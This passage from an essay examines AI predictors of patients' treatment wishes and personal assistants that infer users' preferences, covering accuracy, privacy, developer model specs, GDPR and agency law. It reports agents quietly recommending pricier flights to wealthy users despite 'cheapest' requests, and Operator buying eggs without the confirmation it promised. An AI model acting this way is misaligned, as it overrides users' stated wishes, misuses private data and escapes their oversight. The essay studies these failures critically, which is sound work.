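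A rough calculation shows how much changes of mind could reduce a model's accuracy. On general survey questions, Park and colleagues' participants matched their own earlier answers about 80% of the time after two weeks. Suppose wishes about resuscitation are equally stable between the time of the data and the loss of capacity, and a model is right about the earlier wish 70.6% of the time. If changes of mind are unrelated to the model's errors, it will be right about the later wish only about 62% of the time (0.706 × 0.8 + 0.294 × 0.2). Real treatment wishes may be more or less stable than this. Earp and colleagues point out that a P4 could include data from a patient's last few weeks, whereas a directive may be many years old. This is an advantage if the recent data are relevant to the treatment choice.

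### Is evidence about a group enough?

Critics of Rid and Wendler's predictor objected that it would treat patients according to facts about other people. If Lena's father refused resuscitation, he would do so for his own reasons, not because he was a 70-year-old widower with a certain level of education. Even a correct prediction, they argued, would fail to respect him as someone who made his own decisions.

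Earp and colleagues designed the P4 partly to meet this objection, since it would learn from the patient's own words. They also doubt that a surrogate needs to know the patient's reasons. If a grandfather wants no treatment if he is in a coma with less than a 25% chance of full recovery, his family can respect that without knowing why. That is true when they know his wish, but if they have only a probability that he would refuse treatment, his reasons could help them tell whether he is an exception.

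A P4 may also rely on data about other people without showing it. Marchegiani imagines a model that has learned that people who order Chinese food and watch horror films tend to refuse life support after severe brain damage. If a patient's records contained nothing more relevant, the model might apply this pattern to her. It would then be predicting her choice from data about other people, as the survey-based predictor does, but with worse data, and its prediction would appear to be based on knowledge of her in particular.

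Errors of this kind may affect some groups more than others. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* notes that Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, partly because of historical mistrust of medicine. A model that learned this pattern could fail to predict that a particular Black patient would refuse resuscitation. A personal model might not correct the error, because medical records often contain less information about the preferences of marginalised patients.

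Some critics demand certainty that a decision matches the patient's wishes. Earp and colleagues reply that no surrogate could meet that standard, and that patients themselves might not either. That seems right, but it leaves open how accurate a predictor should be, and they concede that nobody yet knows what level of accuracy would outweigh its drawbacks.

### Is the predictor either unnecessary or unhelpful?

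Marchegiani's main argument is a dilemma:

1. A patient's records either contain evidence that bears directly on the decision or they don't.
2. If they do, relatives and doctors can read it for themselves, with its date and context, so they don't need a prediction.
3. If they don't, a personalised model can only fall back on patterns from other people, which it presents as though they came from the patient.
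4. So the model is either unnecessary or unhelpful.

If Alice wrote to a friend last month that she could imagine nothing worse than being paralysed and attached to a machine, her family should read the message. If she never mentioned anything like this, a confident answer from the model would mislead them. It would be worse if the answer imitated her writing, because her family might feel that she was speaking to them.

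The weak point is the division into two cases. A patient might never have mentioned life support but have stopped two courses of treatment early, complained about every hospital stay, and often praised a friend who chose to die at home. None of these facts settles the matter, but together they are some evidence of what the patient would want. A retriever could list them and leave the family to combine them. Experiments would have to show whether a model combines them better than a grieving relative. Marchegiani accepts this, and wants any test to compare the P4 with the retriever as well as with human surrogates.

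In a reply published before Marchegiani's paper, Earp and colleagues suggest that a P4 could support its prediction by quoting a dated email, which people could then assess. But a fine-tuned model can't reliably trace its output to a particular document, so somebody would have to check that the email existed. A P4 that looked up the email automatically would contain a retriever, and the remaining disagreement with Marchegiani would be about whether to add a prediction to the retrieved results.

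### Can anyone check whether the prediction was right?

Earp and colleagues accept that it is hard or impossible to establish what an incapacitated patient would have chosen. She may have left no record of her wishes. If doctors withhold treatment and she dies, she can't confirm the decision. If she recovers, her answer may differ from the one she would have given before, because illness can change what a person values. L. A. Paul's argument about transformative experiences applies here too.

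They reply that this is also true of human surrogates, so it is no reason to prefer them. Researchers can still compare methods by testing them all on people who have capacity. They could also record the wishes of people who are about to lose capacity and see which method predicts those wishes best. This is a good answer to anyone who would reject only the machine, but it means most of the evidence will come from hypothetical choices, often made by healthy people who misjudge the odds.

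Checking predictions only against survivors could be badly misleading. Ars Technica's *Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live* describes a hospital project that can confirm its predictions only if patients recover and say what they wanted. In a hypothetical group of 100 patients who will die without treatment and recover with it, a model predicts that 60 want treatment and is right about 54. It predicts that the other 40 would refuse and is right about 20. Its accuracy is 74%, but if doctors follow its predictions, only the 60 treated patients will survive to be interviewed, and the model will appear to be 90% accurate. The 20 patients who wanted treatment but were predicted to refuse it will have died, so they will be missing from the results.

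### Will relatives defer to the machine?

Lena might find it hard to disagree with a system's prediction of what her father wanted. Bioethics Today's *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* warns that if the P4 works well, relatives and doctors might be morally or legally obliged to follow it, and could no longer base the decision on what they think is best for the patient.

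Earp and colleagues would make the P4 optional, counsel families on how to use it, and leave relatives and doctors responsible for the decision. They see some value in disagreement with the prediction, because a daughter who has to explain why she rejects it may notice that she is thinking of her own needs. A prediction could also reassure someone who has always deferred to a domineering parent and now has to decide for them. But one of their reviewers objected that even an optional tool could make relatives feel obliged to use it, especially if decisions that depart from it upset staff. Earp and colleagues agree that it could, and recommend small trials to measure this pressure before wider use.

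On current figures, relatives have little reason to defer to a model. The table shows what would happen on a yes-or-no question if a relative were right 68% of the time, a model were right 70% of the time, and their errors were unrelated.

| | Relative right | Relative wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 47.6% | 22.4% |
| Model wrong | 20.4% | 9.6% |

The two would agree in 57% of cases, and would then be right 83% of the time. When they disagreed, the model would be right 52% of the time, hardly better than a coin toss. Agreement would therefore be useful to know about, while the family should review the evidence again if the two disagreed. In practice, both would tend to make the same mistakes about unusual patients, so their accuracy when they agreed would be somewhat lower than 83%.

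Relatives may also consult an ordinary chatbot. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (2026) examined models that advise caregivers on a patient's treatment. Only 2.4% of neutral responses included a question about the patient's own preferences or a suggestion to check them. A caregiver who relied on such advice might forget to ask a patient who could still answer.

### Using predictions to judge best interests

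Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement*, propose a use that avoids the objection about groups. Doctors in intensive care often have to decide in a patient's best interests. If that means asking what a reasonable person would want, information about what other people want is clearly relevant, even if it doesn't reveal this patient's own view. Weissglass and colleagues argue that predictors could make such decisions faster, more accurate and more consistent, and that developers could use this less controversial setting to test how well the technology works.

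The proposal suits patients who arrive without identification or have no one to speak for them, because the alternative may be the judgement of a doctor who has never met them. But a treatment's popularity is an imperfect guide to whether it is good for a patient. If most people want resuscitation because they overestimate its chance of success, a predictor will recommend it more often than well-informed people would choose it. Researchers should therefore survey people who have first learned what usually happens after each treatment.

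### What carries over to an assistant whose user can be asked

The main argument for preference predictors does not apply to Lena, because she can be asked. A hospital can defend a prediction that is 70% accurate because the patient can't answer and relatives do no better. Even if Lena's assistant predicted her choices more accurately than her sister could, her own answer would almost always be better.

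Checking the prediction is also mostly not a problem, because the assistant can record it and then ask Lena. The assistant faces the hospital's difficulty only if it acts before asking her.

Retrieval would be more useful to Lena than to a hospital. The assistant could show her what she wrote to each employer and to her friends at the time, with the dates, instead of reporting an 80% chance that she will refuse. This avoids most of the privacy problem because she is reading her own messages. She can also say which ones she meant, whereas Alice's family could only guess whether Alice was joking. If an old message mentions her father's illness, Lena will see at once that this reason no longer applies.

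The Singapore project has moved in this direction. Its developers now describe the P4 as a "co-pilot" that shows people weighing difficult treatments which of their values each suggestion is based on and where those values conflict. Now that Lena's father has recovered, he could use a similar tool to write down what he would want if he fell ill again, then go through the draft with Lena, who might otherwise have to guess.

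## What may be inferred, and what may be done with it without asking

Lena's messages from the time of her father's illness could help her assistant understand why she turned down two jobs. They also contain details of his health, which he never agreed to share with the assistant. Lena may have connected her email just to keep track of appointments, without considering what else the assistant could infer from it. The limits on an assistant therefore apply before it acts, to what it infers and where that information goes.

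### Working out what a person has not said

Language models can infer personal facts from remarks about something else. In a 2023 study, *Beyond Memorization*, Robin Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich gave GPT-4 the comments of 520 Reddit users. Its first guess about facts such as age, income or location was right about 85% of the time. In one example, a commuter complains about waiting to make a "hook turn", an unusual right turn that suggests the commuter lives in Melbourne. Human readers had worked out the correct answers from the same profiles, so the model was mostly matching what a careful person could discover. But it needed far less time and money, which makes it practical to profile people on a large scale.

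Newer models look for such facts without being told to. In their September 2026 study of agents that recommend flights, insurance and doctoral programmes, Priyanshu and colleagues gave each invented user an inbox of ten emails. Rich and poor users' emails had the same subject lines but different contents. An email about taxes, for example, mentioned either $847,000 in capital gains or $31,400 in wages. Agents that could see only the subject lines recommended similarly priced flights to both groups. When Gemini 2.5 Flash could open two emails, it chose the two financial ones in 97% of trials, and the flights it recommended cost wealthy users $175 more on average. The emails left little to infer, so this is better evidence of what the model looks for than of how well it reasons.

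A person's income and location are easy to infer from their messages. Personality is harder to infer, and in the study described earlier, people's Facebook posts did little to improve the models' predictions of it. An assistant may therefore be much better at inferring what its user can afford than at inferring her personality.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity helps explain when such knowledge has gone where it shouldn't. In this theory, privacy means information flows as people expect in the setting it came from. Those expectations depend on who the information is about, who passes it to whom, what kind of information it is, and on what terms the person shared it.

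Loupia (2026), in *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, describes an example from OpenAI's current rules. A user tells ChatGPT she is pregnant, and in another conversation asks it to write to her colleagues about changing restaurants. ChatGPT should not mention the pregnancy, because she may want to choose when her colleagues find out. It could still use what it knows to help her pick a restaurant. But if the message asks for somewhere without raw fish and adds that she won't be drinking, her colleagues may guess. So ChatGPT also has to consider what they could infer from the message.

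Sometimes an assistant uses information from one setting in another without anyone else seeing it. Priyanshu and colleagues argue that if a user mentions a retirement account in an email and the agent uses that to choose a flight, it has breached contextual integrity even if the user benefits. Taken strictly, this would also stop Lena's assistant from connecting a message about her father's recovery with a job offer, though she would probably welcome the connection. A more useful test is whether she would object if she learned how the information had been used. She might well object if the assistant had shown her more expensive flats because of her savings.

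### Private knowledge turned against a request

Priyanshu and colleagues tested for this kind of effect in 325,000 trials with 13 models. They created 32 users, all called Alex, one for each combination of two levels each of wealth, employment, health, stability and neighbourhood. The users made identical requests, and each agent recommended five items from a fixed list of 200. Prices never changed, so an agent could treat rich and poor users differently only by recommending different items.

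The table shows, for six of the models, how much more the recommended items cost for wealthy users than for poor ones when the agent could look up all five facts.

| Model | Flight | Insurance, per month | Doctoral programme, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $198 | $284 | $3,467 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $177 | $217 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $176 | $151 | $2,406 |
| GPT-5 | $107 | $191 | $1,061 |
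| GPT-5.5 | $92 | $122 | $763 |
| GPT-5-nano | $13 | $56 | $1,622 |

Eight of the 13 models recommended more expensive options to wealthy users in every category where the researchers had reliable results. Stronger models were no better, and Claude Opus 4.8 showed the largest effect overall. GPT-5-nano looked up the same financial facts but barely used them when choosing flights, so having the information doesn't make the behaviour inevitable.

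Most of the change came from steering wealthy users towards higher prices. Compared with agents that knew nothing about the user, agents with personal information recommended flights that cost wealthy users $85 more and poor users $51 less. The insurance plans they recommended cost wealthy users $172 a month more and poor users $14 a month less, though the $14 difference could be due to chance.

These differences did not necessarily harm anyone. Wealthy people may prefer a more comfortable seat or a lower deductible, and Priyanshu and colleagues don't claim to know whether their users ended up worse off. Requests for the cheapest flight are a clearer test because the user has said what matters. Gemini 2.5 Flash still recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poor ones. The gap was only $21 for GPT-5 and $20 for Claude Opus 4.8. Each average covers five flights, so an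 agent that followed the request exactly would still have averaged more than $91, the lowest price on the list, but it would have recommended the same five flights to both groups.

The agents rarely mentioned that they had weighed price against anything else, so a user would have had no reason to look for a cheaper ticket. Priyanshu and colleagues suspect that the models took "cheapest" to mean the cheapest option this user could comfortably afford. When users set a limit of $200 instead, the gap almost disappeared for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. For a user who wants to save money, giving the assistant a dollar limit is therefore likely to work better than asking for the cheapest ticket.

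The agent in Ellis and Huang's example made the opposite mistake, because it knew too little about the traveller to rule out a very long layover. An assistant can avoid both mistakes by showing the cheapest flight first and then explaining what a little more money would buy.

The researchers also hid one kind of fact at a time. When they hid the financial facts, no model's flight gap was more than $17 in either direction. Hiding employment usually left the gap in place or widened it. For 10 of the 11 models with reliable insurance results, the insurance gap grew, and GPT-5.5's rose from $122 to $171 a month. Priyanshu and colleagues think the models gave more weight to the financial facts they could still see.

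Hiding bank records may not protect people in real life, because an agent could still infer much about their wealth from their jobs and addresses. In this study, a poor user was as likely as a rich one to be an executive or to live in an expensive neighbourhood. Once the financial facts were hidden, the agent had no way to tell the two groups apart, so the gap had to close.

The study used invented people at two extremes of wealth, and each trial was a single request. The differences might be smaller for real users, or larger if an assistant builds a detailed picture of them over several years. Nobody had instructed the agents to favour expensive items or offered them a commission. A company that earned more from expensive bookings would have less reason to look for and fix the problem.

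### What developers tell their models

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents that describe how their models should treat users' wishes. *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, sets out the values that Anthropic wants its Claude models to have. Anthropic published it in January 2026 and uses it in training. OpenAI released a major revision of its equivalent, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now take more consequential actions, so they have to understand people's intentions and values as well as their instructions.

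Both companies want their models to recognise wishes that users haven't stated. Askell and Carlsmith ask Claude to interpret a request "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for a word that means happy may want several to choose from. Someone who asks for an essay to flow better probably doesn't want its content changed. Claude should also consider the goal behind a request and standards the user wouldn't think to mention, such as keeping a program in the same coding language. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the new Model Spec has a subsection on how a model should use conversations, memories and other context to understand what people intend and prefer.

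Under the constitution, Claude should also avoid assuming too much about what a user "really" wants, and should ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. But Askell and Carlsmith also consider it a fault to ask more questions than a simple task needs, so Claude has to judge which tasks are simple. In *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), OpenAI leaves its models a similar judgement, expecting agents to fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling their effects on the world.

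Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to respect people's right to decide matters "within their own life and purview". If a programmer wants a bug fixed in a way Claude thinks is wrong, Claude can object but should then try to do as asked. One of the five values in OpenAI's Model Spec is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Under either document, if Lena tells her assistant to turn down the job, it should not hold the email back because it thinks she is nervous.

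Askell and Carlsmith think pausing for a person's confirmation is most worthwhile just before a potentially destructive action. They also don't want Claude to take actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm, even if a user asks. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) lists several ways to limit the damage from a model's mistakes, including controlling side effects, expressing uncertainty and giving users what they need to make informed decisions. These rules leave more to the model's judgement than Gumbo's outright bar on irreversible steps.

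Anthropic warns that Claude may fall short of its constitution. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, quotes OpenAI's admission that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". OpenAI also says it intends its models' answers to benefit users rather than raise revenue. The flight study suggests that such intentions aren't enough, since the agents favoured expensive tickets without being told to.

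Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He complains that many of the new examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. The pregnancy example may have this weakness, since hardly anyone would defend telling the colleagues. It would be harder to decide whether Lena's assistant, when asking the employer for a later start, may mention that her father has been ill. Mentioning it might get her the extra time, but she told her friends about his illness, not the employer.

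An agent can also break a clear rule. In February 2025 the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked Operator, an early OpenAI agent, to find a cheap dozen eggs for delivery. Operator bought a dozen without asking him, for $31 including delivery and fees. OpenAI had said that Operator would ask for confirmation before completing a purchase, and the company acknowledged that this safeguard had failed.

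Most people who look for eggs intend to buy some, so Operator's purchase fitted a reasonable guess about what Fowler eventually wanted. But he had asked only for a search and cared about the price, so the purchase annoyed him. In the constitution's terms, Operator interpreted his request too liberally.

Agents have improved greatly since then, but the case is still a reason not to rely on a model to check its own actions. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes two further safeguards for its current agents. Users can write custom rules about what a dot may do alone, and a separate check runs before it acts. Lena could write a rule requiring her approval for any reply to an employer. But she would have to think of it beforehand, which many users would not do.

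### Decisions about a person and the data behind them

The law treats decisions that organisations make about a person differently from acts done in that person's name. The main European Union rule on decisions about a person is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by another law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human review and contest the decision.

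The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this rule broadly in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated a score and that lenders made the decisions. In December 2023 the court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

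So a prediction can legally count as a decision if whoever receives it relies on it heavily enough. Suppose the company behind Lena's assistant sold recruiters its estimate that she is 80% likely to refuse, and they stopped offering her jobs. The company could not easily defend itself by saying it had only made a prediction. Lena could also ask how it had reached the figure. In February 2025, the same court held in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data.

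It is less clear whether Article 22 covers a refusal that Lena's assistant sends for her. The refusal affects her significantly, and software alone decided to send it. But the article mainly protects people from organisations that make decisions about them, and the company could argue that it supplied a tool Lena used to make her own decision. If she had explicitly consented to automatic refusals, the company could instead rely on the article's exception for explicit consent.

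The rule may also change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The new wording would make clear that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it instead. The European Parliament and the Council must agree to the change. The United Kingdom, which kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, replaced its own Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The Act permits more automated decisions if people can challenge them, but keeps tighter limits on those that use sensitive data.

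Article 9 of the GDPR generally prohibits the processing of sensitive data, such as facts about someone's health, religion, politics or sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. The Court of Justice has extended this protection to facts that others could infer:

| Case | What the data were | What they could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Lithuanian ethics commission, 2022 | The name of an official's partner, published online | Sexual orientation |
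| Meta, 2023 | Visits to certain websites and apps | Any of the protected facts, depending on the site |
| Lindenapotheke, 2024 | Online orders for medicines sold only in pharmacies | Health |

In the Meta case, the court held that the protection applies regardless of whether the information revealed is correct or the company was trying to obtain it. In the Lindenapotheke case, it was enough that the medicines were probably for the customer. A company therefore can't avoid the rule by arguing that its inference is uncertain.

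These rulings affect an assistant that reads everything, because Lena's pharmacy receipts, calendar and donations may all reveal protected facts, even if the assistant uses them only to plan her week. Lena can explicitly consent to this for her own data, but not for her father, whose illness her emails describe in detail. The GDPR exempts what a person does with information in a purely personal or household activity, so Lena herself may keep and search those emails. The exemption doesn't cover a company that processes them for her.

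### Acts done in a person's name

In agency law, an agent is someone who acts for another person, called the principal. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* is an influential summary of American law that the American Law Institute published in 2006. Under it, an agent has actual authority to do something if they reasonably believe, from the principal's words or conduct towards them, that the principal wants it done.

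This rule allows some inference. If a human secretary had declined ten sales calls for Lena and she had never objected, the secretary could reasonably conclude that she wanted the eleventh declined too. But Lena's two refusals were messages to employers, not instructions to the secretary about who should answer the next offer, so they gave the secretary no authority to answer it.

The employer might still be entitled to rely on the email. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a principal is bound if her own words or conduct led the other side to reasonably believe that the agent could act for her. If Lena had let her secretary arrange the interviews and discuss the salary, the employer could fairly assume that a refusal from the same address had her approval. Her complaint would then be against the secretary, and she might have lost the job.

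A principal can also approve an unauthorised act afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. If Lena learned about the refusal and wrote to thank the employer for its time, she would probably have ratified the refusal, and the law would treat it much as if she had authorised it from the start. To ratify it, she must know the important facts. If the secretary hadn't told her that the employer had raised its offer, her note might not count as ratification.

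An assistant that can ask the user to ratify a decision afterwards could be tempted to act first, since it expects approval 80% of the time. But in the other 20% of cases, the user may not get the job back by refusing to ratify.

These rules are hard to apply to software. The *Restatement* treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, not as an agent. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted, allows programs to form a contract even if no person reviewed their actions. A court might therefore attribute the assistant's email to Lena as if she had sent it with a faulty tool, without asking what she had authorised. She could have less protection than if a human secretary had made the same mistake.

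She would also lose the protection of the duties that a human agent owes. An agent must be loyal to the principal, follow her lawful instructions and not use her confidential information for anyone else's benefit. If a travel agent is told to find the cheapest flight but notices the client's tax return and offers only expensive seats, the agent breaches the duty to follow instructions, even if he earns no commission. A program can't owe such a duty, so the user would have to show that the company behind it did, or rely on consumer law and the company's own terms of service.

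### When the permission itself is a prediction

Consent under the GDPR requires a statement or clear affirmative action by the person concerned. In Planet49 (2019), the Court of Justice ruled that a box the website had already ticked does not count as consent, even if the user could have unticked it. An assistant that shares its user's data because it predicts she would agree has in effect ticked the box for her, though with better evidence than the website had.

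*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* reports how good that evidence can be. The researchers asked roughly 200 Americans to imagine training a personal assistant, and showed them tasks in areas such as travel, health and finance. For each piece of data, participants chose to share it always, share it this time, refuse this time or refuse always. A model then predicted their answers from their other decisions, facts such as their age and attitude to privacy, and the decisions of similar people.

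The model's overall accuracy was 85.1%, but predicting "share" every time would have been right 69.3% of the time, because that proportion of the answers in the test data were permissions. The model made about half as many errors as this baseline. Without any of a person's past decisions, its accuracy was only 66.9%, slightly worse than the baseline. Decisions on one to four tasks raised its accuracy to 77.7%.

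The model predicted permission for 15.2% of the data that people had refused to share, and refusal for 14.8% of the data they would have shared. With 2,319 refusals in the test, an agent following its predictions would have wrongly shared data about 350 times. Wrongly sharing data is worse than wrongly withholding it, because an assistant can share the data later but can't make a recipient forget it.

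Accuracy also varied widely between people. The model was right every time for 12.7% of them, but its accuracy averaged only 69.7% for the least predictable fifth. One person was willing to share data about travel and health but usually refused for shopping, finance and social life. The model was right about this person only 49% of the time, because it kept applying what it had learned in one area to another. Contextual integrity would lead us to expect a person's willingness to share to vary between areas in this way, so the people whose choices the model predicted worst may have been the ones who thought most carefully about where their data went.

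The model predicted decisions about hobbies and fitness goals perfectly, but was right about payment details only 59.1% of the time and employment details 63.6%. People disagree most about sensitive data, where mistakes matter most, so other people's decisions are least helpful there. The model's most confident predictions were right 94.4% of the time but covered only about a quarter of the requests, so users would still have to decide the rest.

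The test also excluded answers that applied only to the present request, because they gave no lasting rule to predict. On average, participants gave such answers for about 55% of the data that a task needed, and chose "always" for about 34% and "never" for about 11%. A model trained only on "always" and "never" answers can learn what people permit, but not when they want to be asked again, which would have been the correct prediction for more than half of the requests.

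People's answers weren't always a good guide to their interests either. When participants wrongly believed that a task needed certain data, they agreed to share it 78% of the time. An assistant that learned from such decisions would keep sharing too much but still be accurate by the study's measure. It could reduce the harm by first checking whether a task needs the data, which doesn't require predicting anything about the user.

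An assistant could also act more freely on predicted refusals than on predicted permission. If it expects Lena to refuse, it can withhold the data and tell her so, and she can easily correct it. If it expects her to agree, it could share harmless details but ask about anything sensitive. That would include employment details, since the model misclassified 28.6% of refusals to share them as permission. A recruiter who learns Lena's current salary through such an error can use it to offer her less.
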